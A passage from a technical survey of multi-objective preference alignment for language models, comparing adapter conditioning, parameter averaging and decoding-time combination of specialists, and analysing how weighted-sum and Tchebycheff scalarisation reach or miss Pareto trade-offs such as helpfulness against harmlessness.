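When a user's weight is written in the prompt as a number such as "0.8", the model has to learn from examples how that number should affect its responses. A developer can instead build the weights into the model's calculations, usually through an adapter, which is a small set of parameters added to a layer of the network. Training changes only the adapter.

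Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, build each adapter from a few simple patterns, each multiplied by a number that sets its strength. If W₀ is a layer's original matrix of parameters, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + Σⱼ σⱼPⱼ + s × Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ.

Each P and Q is a rank-one matrix, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row. Training sets the patterns, the strengths σ and the scaling factor s. The user supplies the weights w, one for each objective, which set the strengths of the Q patterns. The scaling factor is needed because the learned strengths were often between 0.00001 and 0.01, and raw weights such as 0.8 would have swamped them.

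Each training step draws random weights, inserts them in every adapted layer and trains the model to improve on the objectives, weighted by those values. The method works with RLHF, DPO or supervised training, and Zhong and colleagues tested it with up to ten objectives. They also prove that it can recover the whole Pareto front, under assumptions that the next section examines.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, gave each objective a full adapter of its own. Their method, LambdaMix, sets each adapted layer to

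W = W₀ + c × (w₁A₁ + … + wₖAₖ),

where Aᵢ is the adapter for objective i and c is a constant. A training step picks weights, mixes the adapters accordingly and has the mixed model write a group of answers. It normalises each reward within the group, as in the batch normalisation discussed earlier, and combines the rewards using the same weights. The update then changes every adapter with a non-zero weight. The helpfulness adapter therefore also learns from the harmlessness reward, and both adapters learn how to work together.

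Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with their own implementation of weights in the prompt, using Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, and rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Across eleven weight settings for each method, the average scores varied by 1.93 points for helpfulness and 1.98 for harmlessness with LambdaMix, but by only 0.30 and 0.38 with weights in the prompt. For every setting of the prompt-based model, there was a LambdaMix setting that beat it.

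They also tested two variants to find out why the method worked. One varied the adapter mix during training but kept the reward weights equal, and the other did the reverse. Both had ranges below 0.2 points, so users had almost no control. The control comes from training each adapter mix on the trade-off it is supposed to deliver.

These are strong results, but all of the paper's tasks have only two objectives. On one of the four models, Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes between separate adapters had a better Pareto front. The normalisation also does not solve the exchange-rate problem from the previous section. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that their training does not necessarily optimise any fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

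### Averaging separately trained models

Rewarded Soups, the method of Rame and colleagues, trains a specialist for each objective and never trains on mixtures at all. All the specialists start from the same model. When a user picks weights, the method averages the specialists' parameters:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₖθₖ,

where θᵢ is the long list of parameters of specialist i. With 80% on helpfulness and 20% on brevity, every parameter of the new model is 0.8 times its value in the helpfulness specialist plus 0.2 times its value in the brevity specialist. Two objectives need two training runs, however many weights people want to try.

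It is surprising that this works, because a neural network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks could easily be useless. The method relies on linear mode connectivity, which Rame and colleagues state as the hypothesis that, on each reward, the averaged model should do at least as well as the weighted average of the specialists' results. If the specialists score 8 and 4 for helpfulness, an equal mix should score at least 6.

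The shared starting point makes this plausible, because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way, and a network is closer to linear over short distances. The property fails for networks trained separately from scratch.

Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B with several pairs of reward models, and the hypothesis held. On two summarisation tasks, they compared averaging two specialists, which takes two training runs, with a full series of MORLHF runs. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. Averaging did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

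Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show with a small example how averaging can miss the best model. Imagine a model with only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²
r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The specialist for r₁ settles at (1, 1) and the specialist for r₂ at (3, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which gives an equally weighted reward of −3.5. The optimum for equal weights is (2, −0.6), with a reward of −2.6. Because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁, a good compromise should be closer to r₂'s optimal value of y. Averaging doesn't account for this because the specialists' positions show only where each reward is highest, not how steeply it falls away.

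Bone Soup instead trains the models it will average on mixed rewards. In the example, one model trains on 60% r₁ and 40% r₂, and the other on the reverse. They settle at about (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71), which average to about (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum. The number of training runs stays the same.

Each ingredient now reflects a mix of objectives, so a user's weights must be converted into weights on the ingredients. Suppose the ingredients use mixes of 70/30 and 30/70. A user who wants 70/30 gets the first ingredient unchanged, and one who wants 50/50 gets an equal average of the two. A user who wants 80/20 gets 1.25 times the first ingredient minus 0.25 times the second. Preferences more lopsided than 70/30 or 30/70 therefore require a model outside the range between the two ingredients, where the argument for averaging no longer applies directly.

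In tests on Llama-2-7B with rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, Bone Soup's front covered an area of 1.24, compared with 1.06 for Rewarded Soups (larger is better). Xie and colleagues scored their models with reward models and GPT-4, not human judges.

Another remedy is to make the training linear. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) replaces the network with a first-order approximation around its starting point, so that changes for different objectives can be added together accurately. With a 1-billion-parameter model and 100 test prompts, this gave smoother trade-offs between helpfulness and verbosity than adding together ordinary DPO updates. Training each objective took about 3.5 hours instead of 2.5. The test is too small to show whether the approach would work for large models.

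### Combining predictions while the model writes

Another option is to keep the specialist models separate and combine their predictions. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this with a formula that follows directly from the KL penalty.

Fix a prompt, and let p_ref(y) be the probability that the reference model gives to answer y. A new model p has the training objective

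Σ p(y) × [R(y) − β log(p(y) / p_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Now define

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for R(y) gives

R(y) = β log(p*(y) / p_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Putting that into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p*).

The first term doesn't depend on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so p* is the best possible model. This proves the formula quoted in the introduction.

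The expression for R(y) also works in reverse, since it recovers the reward from a trained model. If specialist pᵢ is the best model for reward rᵢ, then

rᵢ(y) = β log(pᵢ(y) / p_ref(y)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it can't affect the ranking. The weighted sum of the rewards is therefore

R(y) = β × Σ wᵢ log(pᵢ(y) / p_ref(y)) + a constant.

Substituting this into the formula for p* gives a model proportional to

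p_ref(y) × Π (pᵢ(y) / p_ref(y))^wᵢ.

Because the weights sum to 1, p_ref cancels. The best model for the weighted sum is

p(y) = p₁(y)^w₁ × p₂(y)^w₂ × … × pₖ(y)^wₖ / Z′,

where Z′ again makes the probabilities sum to 1. It is the normalised product of the specialists, each raised to the power of its weight, and computing it needs neither the rewards nor any further training.

In the inflation example, suppose β is 1 and the reference model writes the three answers equally often. The helpfulness specialist then writes the full page 88% of the time and the paragraph 12%, while the brevity specialist writes the single line 95% of the time and the paragraph 5%. With equal weights, the formula multiplies the square roots of the two specialists' probabilities for each answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The combined model writes the paragraph 51% of the time, the single line 31% and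 the full page 19%, the same as a model trained on the weighted sum. The paragraph comes out ahead because multiplying favours answers that neither specialist makes very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities would give the paragraph only 8%, and the model would mostly alternate between the full page and the single line.

The derivation assumes that all the specialists started from the same reference model and trained with the same β. If they didn't, the exponents are no longer the user's weights. Suppose β was 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.1 for brevity. The brevity specialist has then moved further from the reference model for each point of reward, so combining the two with equal exponents gives the best model for weights of 1/3 on helpfulness and 2/3 on brevity, rather than the equal weights the user stated.

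Z′ also can't be computed in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Shi and colleagues instead apply the rule one token at a time, choosing the token with the highest product of the specialists' probabilities. This only approximates the best whole answer, because a token that looks best now may lead to a worse answer later. The method also assumes that each specialist is optimal for its own reward, but real training only gets close to that.

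With three equally weighted objectives, the method achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging parameters. It generally did better than MORLHF on summaries but worse when balancing harmlessness against humour. Unlike parameter averaging, it can combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Bone Soup did better in Xie and colleagues' comparison of helpfulness and harmlessness, with an area of 1.24 against 1.08.

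### Cost, memory and who can change the weights

Karouzos and Aletras compare the resources that several approaches need on Qwen3.5-9B with two objectives. All of the approaches use adapters, so the storage figures exclude the original model, which every approach needs.

| Approach | Training runs | Answers written in training | Adapter parameters stored | Weights available | Where the weights act |
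|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per choice of weights | 5 | 160,000 | 33.1 million | 5 settings | Reward used in training |
| Averaged specialists | 2 | 64,000 | 13.2 million | Any | Parameters |
| Weights in the prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 6.6 million | Any | Text the model reads |
| Jointly trained adapters (LambdaMix) | 1 | 32,000 | 13.2 million | Any | Mix of adapters |

Combining predictions needs the same training as averaging specialists, but takes more memory and computation to run. All the specialists must be in memory together, and each must process every token, so the computation needed to write an answer grows with the number of objectives. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory load by using adapters or spreading the models over several machines.

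Putting the preference weights in the prompt adds the least overhead to serving, because one unchanged model can answer people with different weights. Averaging requires a new set of model parameters for each choice of weights. Gupta and colleagues give this as a reason against averaging in a busy service, even when only adapters need mixing. The objection doesn't apply if the preference weights rarely change, since a developer can merge the parameters once and then run an ordinary model.

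Separate specialists are more convenient when the objectives change. To add humour as an objective in Rewarded Soups, a developer trains one more specialist, whereas a model that reads the user's weights from the prompt would need retraining on all the objectives together.

Which approach gives the best answers is less clear. Gupta and colleagues found that their prompt-based model offered better trade-offs than averaged specialists, while Karouzos and Aletras found that weights in the prompt had little effect compared with jointly trained adapters. The two teams used different models, training algorithms and data, and each team's own method did best in its comparison, as in most of the other studies here. Most scores also came from the reward models used in training. LambdaMix provides the most informative evidence about what causes the differences in results, because its variants differ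 only in what the weights control.

The last column of the table matters most for security. Weights in the prompt are part of the text the model reads. An application can fill them in itself and offer the user a slider with a limited range, but it can't guarantee that the model will ignore other numbers further down the prompt. When the weights set a mix of adapters, an average of parameters or the exponents in a product, they enter the calculation separately from the text. A user's message can't alter them, and the company running the model can check them or refuse values outside a permitted range. The message can still ask for something harmful, and the model may comply even when the weights are safe.

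This protection depends on who runs the model, since anyone who downloads it can set the preference weights at will. Using separate specialist models adds another risk, because one of them is trained only on helpfulness. Rewarded Soups returns exactly that specialist when the weight on harmlessness is 0. Shi and colleagues' formula also accepts negative weights, provided the total is 1. They present this as an advantage, but a negative weight on harmlessness again risks rewarding harm.

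Developers also decide which objectives users can adjust. Dong and colleagues left hate speech out of SteerLM's attributes because they always wanted it switched off. They kept toxicity and violence, and mention video-game characters as a use for toxic answers. Karouzos and Aletras recommend testing the available settings for harmful outputs before release and restricting them where needed. A company can easily enforce such restrictions when its own software passes the settings to the model, but this is much harder when the settings are written in the prompt.

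## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum reach, and which does it miss?

Most methods in the previous section train a model to write answers with a high weighted sum. Some good answers don't have the highest weighted sum under any choice of weights, so even a perfectly trained model would never prefer them.

Suppose a user asks which medicines are dangerous to take together. A full answer, with doses that would help a poisoner, scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. A refusal scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. A careful answer, which names the combinations to avoid but leaves out the doses, scores 0.45 on each.

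Neither the full answer nor the refusal beats the careful answer on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front. But the careful answer never has the highest weighted sum. Its sum is 0.45 whatever the weights are, while the full answer's sum equals the weight on helpfulness and the refusal's equals the weight on harmlessness, and one of those weights is always at least 0.5.

### Pushing a line outward

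Each answer can be plotted as a point on a chart, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. With equal weights, the line falls one unit for each unit to the right. With 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, it falls four units. Raising the total moves the line outward without changing its slope, and the best answer is the last one it touches. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane.

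A point on the front is supported if some such line touches it last. The full answer and the refusal are supported. The careful answer lies just behind the line that joins them, so a line moving outward always reaches it before at least one of the others. The careful answer would need more than 0.5 on each objective to win. If it scored 0.55 on each, it would win whenever the weight on helpfulness was between 0.45 and 0.55.

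Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, give a geometrical argument for the general rule that weighted sums reach every part of the front only if the front is convex, meaning here that it has no dents. The paragraph about inflation won at some weights because its scores, 7 for helpfulness and 6 for brevity, put it above the straight line between the scores of the full page and the single-line answer. On that line, a helpfulness of 7 goes with a brevity of about 4.3. If the paragraph had scored 4 for brevity, no weights would have selected it, though it would still have been briefer than the full page and more helpful than the single-line answer.

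Trying more weights doesn't help, and neither does changing the units, because stretching one axis of the chart keeps straight lines straight. Applying a nonlinear function to the scores can help. For example, if the developer takes the square root of each score before adding, the careful answer gets about 0.67 at equal weights and the other two still get 0.5.

A supported point can also be easy to overlook. If the careful answer scored 0.51 on each objective, it would win only for helpfulness weights between 0.49 and 0.51. *SURF* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weights so that repeated runs cover the front evenly. This helps find points that win over a narrow range of weights, but a weighted sum still can't select points that don't win at any weight.

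Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much an inward-curving front matters in a simple game where a submarine looks for treasure. More valuable treasure is farther away, and each step carries a penalty of 1. The front has ten points. With 11 choices of weights, training on weighted sums ended up with only the two extremes. Pareto Q-learning, which compares whole reward vectors instead of adding up their entries, found nine points.

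Quality is usually measured by the area a set of solutions covers. The two extremes covered 778 of a possible 802 units, or 97%, even though they missed eight of the ten trade-offs. A high score is therefore weak evidence that users can choose among many trade-offs.

### Can randomness fill the dents?

The submarine follows a fixed route once training is over, whereas a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Zhong and colleagues use this to prove that Panacea, their method of putting the weights inside an adapter, recovers the entire Pareto front with weighted sums. The argument goes as follows:

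1. Take any two models. A third model could copy one of them with probability p and the other the rest of the time.
2. The third model's average rewards lie on the straight line between the averages of the other two. The set of attainable averages therefore contains the line between any two of its points, so it has no dents.
3. At every point on the edge of such a set, one can draw a line (or plane) that touches the set without cutting into it. If the point is on the Pareto front, none of the weights that give this line its slope are negative. Every point on the front therefore has the highest weighted sum for some weights.

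In the example, a model that flips a coin between the full answer and the refusal averages 0.5 on each objective. The careful answer scores 0.45 on each, so it is no longer on the Pareto front of average scores when models can randomize.

Zhong and colleagues state step 2 as an equality, which isn't quite right with a KL penalty, because the penalty for a mixture can be smaller than the average of the two penalties. It is never larger, so the mixture does at least as well on every objective and the conclusion still holds.

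The theorem assumes that the trained model reaches the highest possible weighted sum for every choice of weights, and that it can represent every probability distribution over answers. Zhong and colleagues consider both assumptions easy to satisfy. Lee and colleagues call the second "an idealization for any single parameterization". It is plausible for one prompt, because a model can choose its first word at random, "Sure" or "Sorry", and continue accordingly. It is much harder for one set of parameters to produce the right probabilities on every prompt and for every choice of weights.

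Even if both assumptions hold, the theorem is about averages, while a user who asks one question gets one reply. With the coin flip, half the people who ask about medicines get the poisoner's doses, the other half get a refusal, and nobody gets the careful answer. A model could produce the same averages without randomness by answering half of all prompts in full and refusing the rest. Such uneven replies would merely be annoying if the objective were brevity, but an average harmlessness score of 0.5 is not reassuring if half the replies score 0.

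The weights don't give the user much control over the coin flip either. At equal weights, the full answer, the refusal and every mixture of the two have a weighted sum of 0.5, so training doesn't favor any of them. At all other weights, either the full answer or the refusal scores highest. The theorem guarantees the front only "for almost every preference", so the model may still fail at equal weights, the only weights at which the mixtures are optimal in this example.

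A KL penalty makes the model's choice less extreme. Suppose the reference model writes the three answers equally often, the weights are equal and β is 0.1. By the formula from the introduction, the trained model writes the full answer 38% of the time, the refusal 38% and the careful answer 23%. If the reference model instead writes the careful answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, the trained model writes the careful answer 71% of the time. An unsupported answer can therefore be common if the reference model favours it, even though the weighted sum makes it less likely.

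### What do fixed weights miss in practice?

Lu and colleagues argue that fixed weights are a serious limitation for language models. They start from the same geometry and add that the mapping from a model's parameters to its average rewards is highly non-linear and non-convex, so no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) also warns that large parts of the front may be unreachable, and proposes an evolutionary search that compares reward vectors directly.

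Zhong and colleagues describe the outcomes that some model could produce if training were perfect, while Lu and colleagues describe how training moves through the parameters. The set of possible outcomes can be convex even when the mapping from parameters to rewards is not. For example, a language model's next-word probabilities are a non-linear function of its parameters, but they can still approximate any mixture of distributions as closely as one likes. Non-convexity certainly makes training harder, because a model can get stuck where no small change improves the weighted sum, even though a much better model exists.

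As a remedy, Lu and colleagues propose two ways to change the weights during training. The first keeps the relative weights a person has chosen but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on how much the latest version of the model extends the front. This changes how strongly the model learns at each step, but not which answer has the highest weighted sum. The second uses no human preferences. It raises the weight of objectives on which the model still has a lot to learn and whose training also helps the others.

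They tested both on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with rewards for correct, concise and clear solutions to maths problems. These are averages over the best versions of the model from each run, with GRPO as the training algorithm and the second way of changing the weights:

| Weights during training | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
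| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring conciseness and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Changing | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

Solutions became more than 20% shorter and somewhat clearer with no loss of accuracy. With another training algorithm, RLOO, solutions also became shorter and clearer, but accuracy was 82%, compared with 83% for the best fixed weights.

These gains are useful, but they are not evidence of dents. If a model has the highest possible weighted sum and all the weights are positive, no other model can be better on every objective, because it would then have a higher weighted sum. So if a method beats fixed-weight runs on every objective, those runs had not reached their own optimum. Showing that a dent matters would require a good trade-off that, for every choice of weights, has a lower weighted sum than some other outcome. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026)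 reports that weighted sums explored the front irregularly in a language-model alignment task and attributes this to non-convexity, but a failure of training could also explain it.

Changing the weights automatically also doesn't suit user control well. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the weight on conciseness started at a third and quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. This makes sense for a developer who wants one good model, but a user who asked for equal weights would not get them.

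Zhong and colleagues' experiments don't settle the matter either. They report smooth, convex fronts for helpfulness and harmlessness, as their theory predicts, but models that maximise weighted sums form a convex front even if the set of possible outcomes has dents, because they skip the dents. Tchebycheff scalarisation is a better test because it can reach outcomes inside dents. Zhong and colleagues trained two models with it, and the fronts covered slightly less area than with weighted sums (0.317 against 0.322, and 0.334 against 0.337). This suggests that there are no large dents in that task.

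Sometimes two objectives conflict so little that a weighted sum has hardly any trade-offs to miss. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a two-objective search for better harnesses, the software that surrounds an AI agent. On one benchmark, two harnesses were on the Pareto front in the early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict much more. Lee and colleagues found that reward models for the two ranked pairs of a dialogue model's answers in the same order only 26% of the time.

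### Measuring the distance from an ideal

Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the sum with the worst shortfall. The developer first sets an ideal point z, usually the best attainable score on each objective taken separately, even if no answer achieves them all. Each answer then gets the score

max over i of wᵢ(zᵢ − rᵢ),

which is its largest weighted shortfall from the ideal, and the answer with the lowest score wins. With an ideal point of (1, 1), the answers about medicines get these scores, with the weight on helpfulness given first:

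| Answer | Weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Weights 0.6 / 0.4 | Weights 0.8 / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer (1, 0) | 0.500 | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| Careful answer (0.45, 0.45) | **0.275** | **0.33** | 0.44 |
| Refusal (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The careful answer now wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.35 and 0.65. On the chart, points with equal scores form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, and the corner can touch points inside a dent in the front. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, describe the general result that every point on the front is optimal for some choice of weights, whatever the front's shape.

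However, the score now depends only on the worse of the two weighted shortfalls, so the weights are no longer exchange rates. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, a shortfall of 0.1 in helpfulness is as bad as one of 0.4 in harmlessness. If one weighted shortfall is worse, reducing the other doesn't improve the score.

The result also depends on whether the developer applies the formula to each reply or to averages across replies. The coin flip between the full answer and the refusal averages (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.25 at equal weights and beats the careful answer's 0.275, since lower is better. If the formula is applied to each reply before averaging, the coin flip scores 0.5 and the careful answer wins. A developer who wants balanced replies therefore has to score each reply separately. With a weighted sum, both methods give the same result. Panacea's version uses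 averages, so in this example it would still favour the coin flip.

Tchebycheff scalarisation is also harder to train with. Training adjusts parameters by following slopes, and the maximum has a sharp kink where a different objective becomes the worst. Chen and colleagues give a slow convergence rate, with about four times as many steps needed to halve the error. One remedy is to smooth the kink, and *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed version for simulated city-planning problems with non-convex fronts. But *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to use a related smooth formula with PPO, in which the training signal became too noisy for the algorithm's usual safeguards to control.

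In practice, Tchebycheff scalarisation does not always find more trade-offs than the weighted sum. In the submarine game, Shah and Jeewa found that it reached three of the ten points, while the weighted sum reached two. In a second game, with three objectives and a front of unknown shape, it found nine solutions, while the weighted sum found twelve that also covered a larger area. Tchebycheff scalarisation is guaranteed to have suitable weights for every point, but training still has to find the point.

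Language models pose a further problem. Specialists' rewards can be recovered only up to unknown constants. These constants affect which shortfall is largest, so the formula for combining specialists' predictions doesn't carry over.

### Weights of zero

A weighted sum can also pick an answer that isn't on the front when an objective has zero weight. Suppose two answers both score 0.9 for helpfulness, but one scores 0.2 for harmlessness and the other 0.8. With all the weight on helpfulness, they tie, and the model may write either one. The more harmful answer is only weakly Pareto optimal, because no other answer is better on every objective, but another is better on one and equal on the rest. Lee and colleagues note that a weighted sum guarantees full Pareto optimality only if every weight is positive.

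In theory, a very small positive weight on harmlessness breaks the tie, but this guarantee provides little safety. With weights of 0.99 on helpfulness and 0.01 on harmlessness, the safer answer scores 0.006 higher. If β is 0.1 and the reference model writes both answers equally often, the model is only about 6% more likely to write the safer answer than the harmful one.

Tchebycheff scalarisation can tie two answers even when all the weights are positive and one answer is better on one objective and equal on the other. With an ideal point of (1, 1) and weights of 0.5 each, answers scoring (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) both get 0.25. Chen and colleagues point out that the winner is certain to be Pareto optimal only if no other answer ties with it.

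### Asking for scores that no answer has

SteerLM and Rewards-in-Context prompt the model with target scores, so in principle they can reach the trade-offs in dents that a weighted sum misses. A request for 0.45 on both objectives describes the careful answer exactly, even though that answer is unsupported. But a user can also ask for 0.3 on both and get a needlessly bad answer, or ask for a combination of scores that no answer can achieve.

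Rewards-in-Context often converts weights into targets that no answer can meet. In the medicines example, the target is (1, 1) at equal weights and (1, 0.4) with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, but none of the three answers has either pair of scores. The target is attainable only when all the weight is on one objective.

Tchebycheff scalarisation also uses the point (1, 1), but only to measure how far each real answer falls short. A model trained on target scores has no such measure and no answers scoring (1, 1) to imitate, so its training doesn't determine which compromise it will make. It might write the careful answer, or it might meet one target and ignore the other. Lee and colleagues add that these methods need to know the range of each reward in advance. But the developer also needs to know which scores can occur together, not just that each can reach 1.

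### When specialists don't contain enough information

Methods that combine separately trained specialists can miss even a supported point. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with four possible answers and two rewards. Two of the answers score (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a good compromise scores (0.5, 0.5), and a poor answer scores (0, 0).

Suppose we train the specialists without a penalty for diverging from the reference model. Each then always gives the answer that scores 1 on its own reward. At equal weights, the compromise has the highest weighted sum, but the specialists would be the same if the compromise and the dud swapped scores. A rule that uses only the specialists, the reference model and the weights would give the same result in both cases, so it must do badly in one of them.

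Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this. Unless the training penalty is a barrier function, any rule for combining specialists, whether it averages their parameters or combines their predictions, will fall arbitrarily far short of the best model for some rewards. Roughly, a barrier function is a penalty that gets steeper without limit as an answer's probability approaches zero, so training never completely rules out an answer the reference model could write. The KL penalty has this property. Total variation and chi-squared, two other measures of the difference between models, do not, and Shi and colleagues advise against using them here.

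With the KL penalty, the specialists' small probabilities contain the missing information. If β is 0.1 and the reference model writes all four answers equally often, each specialist writes the compromise about 0.7% of the time and the dud about 0.005% of the time. A model that combines the specialists at equal weights writes the compromise 98% of the time.

Real specialists get those small probabilities only roughly right. Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound on the harm this does, which grows with the largest error in the log probability of any answer. A specialist that is accurate about its most likely answers can therefore still spoil the combination if it is badly wrong about a rare one, and good compromises are often rare answers for every specialist. A model trained directly on mixed rewards doesn't have this weakness, because it can learn from the compromise's actual scores.

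## When does changing the weights move the answer too far, too little or the wrong way?

Changing the weights tilts the line used to find the answer with the highest weighted sum. If a model always gives that answer, most tilts don't change which answer it gives. In the inflation example, the paragraph wins at every helpfulness weight between 3/7 and 2/3. At 2/3, the paragraph and the full page tie because the line runs along the edge of the front that joins them. At any higher weight, the full page wins.

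The same control therefore has too little effect at most settings and too much at a few. The longer the edge, the larger the jump. In the medicines example, the only edge runs from the full answer to the refusal, so moving the weight across 0.5 changes both scores by a whole point, and no other change of weights has any effect.

### Near-ties

These jumps don't show up in the weighted sum. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best model for one set of weights is still nearly the best for similar weights. If no weight changes by more than d, the old model's weighted reward is at most 2dM below that of the best model for the new weights, where M is the largest sum of the absolute values of any model's average rewards. Suppose a user raises the weight on helpfulness from 0.66 to 0.70. The full page now scores 6.9 and the paragraph 6.7, so keeping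 the paragraph would lower the weighted reward by only 0.2 (the bound allows 1.04).

Kim and colleagues use this result to choose a small set of models that serves every user nearly optimally. They judge this by the total score, however, and two answers with almost the same total can read very differently. The researchers warn that someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they wanted from weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

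Near-ties also make the choice sensitive to errors in the scores. Karmakar and colleagues prove a theorem about this for *Swiss-Knife*, their step-by-step steering system. The first part shows that if a system always picks the top-scoring candidate, and each score can be off by more than half the gap between the best two, errors can lower the leader and raise the runner-up enough to switch the choice. At a helpfulness weight of 0.66, the paragraph leads the full page by 6.66 to 6.62, so errors of just over 0.02 are enough.

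The second part covers a system that compares candidates in pairs and then samples. Candidate i has a score μᵢ and gets the rating

Rᵢ = Σ g((μᵢ − μⱼ) / s(σᵢ, σⱼ)),

where the sum runs over all its rivals j. The system then picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(Rᵢ/T). The theorem states that

change in probabilities ≤ [2(N − 1)L / (T × s_min)] × largest error in any score.

The quantities are:

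- **Change in probabilities:** the total variation distance, which is the most that the probability of any group of candidates can change. It runs from 0 to 1, and a system that always takes the top score can reach 1 at a near-tie.
- **N:** the number of candidates. Each takes part in N − 1 comparisons, and errors can affect both scores in a comparison, which gives the factor 2(N − 1).
- **L:** the steepest slope of g, the S-shaped function that turns a lead into a result. It is about 0.4 for the normal curve that *Swiss-Knife* uses.
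- **s_min:** the smallest scale for a comparison. Each σ is an estimate of how uncertain a score is, and s combines two of them, so that a lead counts for less when the scores are uncertain. Putting in the two smallest σ's gives s_min.
- **T:** the temperature. Higher values make the sampling more even.

*Swiss-Knife* uses seven candidates and a temperature of 8. If s_min is 1, errors of 0.02 can change the probabilities by at most about 0.012.

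This comes mostly from sampling. A step in the same proof shows that sampling directly from the scores, without any pairwise comparisons, would keep the change below the largest error divided by T. A system that compared candidates in pairs but always chose the top-rated one would still switch answers abruptly at a tie. The comparisons help when errors are large, because each one adds or subtracts at most half a point, however wrong a score is.

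This stability also weakens the user's control. With seven candidates, ratings must lie between −3 and 3, so at a temperature of 8 the best candidate is at most 2.1 times as likely to be sampled as the worst. These figures don't describe the finished system exactly, because it rescales the ratings and adds the scores in again before sampling, but its results also changed little with the weights.

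The theorem covers errors in scores, not changes in weights. New weights also change each candidate's combined score, so the same bound would apply if the σ's stayed fixed. In *Swiss-Knife*, the σ's change with the weights, because the weights also combine the uncertainties of the separate scorers. The bound also covers only one step of generating the answer, and a different choice at an early step can lead to a very different answer.

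### Deriving the effect of a small change

A KL penalty turns the jumps into slopes, and a short derivation gives their steepness. The result is a standard property of exponential families, the class of probability distributions to which the penalised optimum belongs. Fix a prompt and start from the ideal model for weights w₁ to wₖ:

p(y) = p_ref(y) × e^((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₖrₖ(y))/β) / Z.

For now, let the weights vary freely, without having to sum to 1.

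1. Take logarithms: log p(y) = log p_ref(y) + (w₁r₁(y) + … + wₖrₖ(y))/β − log Z.
2. Differentiate with respect to wᵢ. The first term doesn't change, and the second gives rᵢ(y)/β. Z is the sum over all answers of the terms above it, so the derivative of log Z is E[rᵢ]/β, where E[rᵢ] is the average of reward i over the model's answers. The total is (rᵢ(y) − E[rᵢ])/β, so answers that are above average on reward i become more likely.
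3. The average of reward j is Σ p(y)rⱼ(y). The derivative of p(y) is p(y) times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

∂E[rⱼ]/∂wᵢ = Σ p(y)rⱼ(y)(rᵢ(y) − E[rᵢ])/β = Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ)/β.

The covariance measures how much the two rewards rise and fall together across the answers the model currently writes to this prompt. A reward's covariance with itself is its variance.

A user whose weights must sum to 1 can raise one only by lowering another. Moving a small amount ε from the second weight to the first changes the average of reward j by about

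ε × [Cov(r₁, rⱼ) − Cov(r₂, rⱼ)] / β.

The table applies this to the three answers about inflation, assuming the reference model writes them equally often. It shows the effect of moving 0.01 of the weight from brevity to helpfulness.

| Starting weight on helpfulness | Penalty β | Change in helpfulness | Change in brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| 0.67 | 1 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
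| 0.50 | 0.1 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| 0.67 | 0.1 | +0.30 | −0.60 |

The control responds fairly evenly with the stronger penalty, but with the weaker one it has little effect at 0.50 and a large one near the tie at 2/3.

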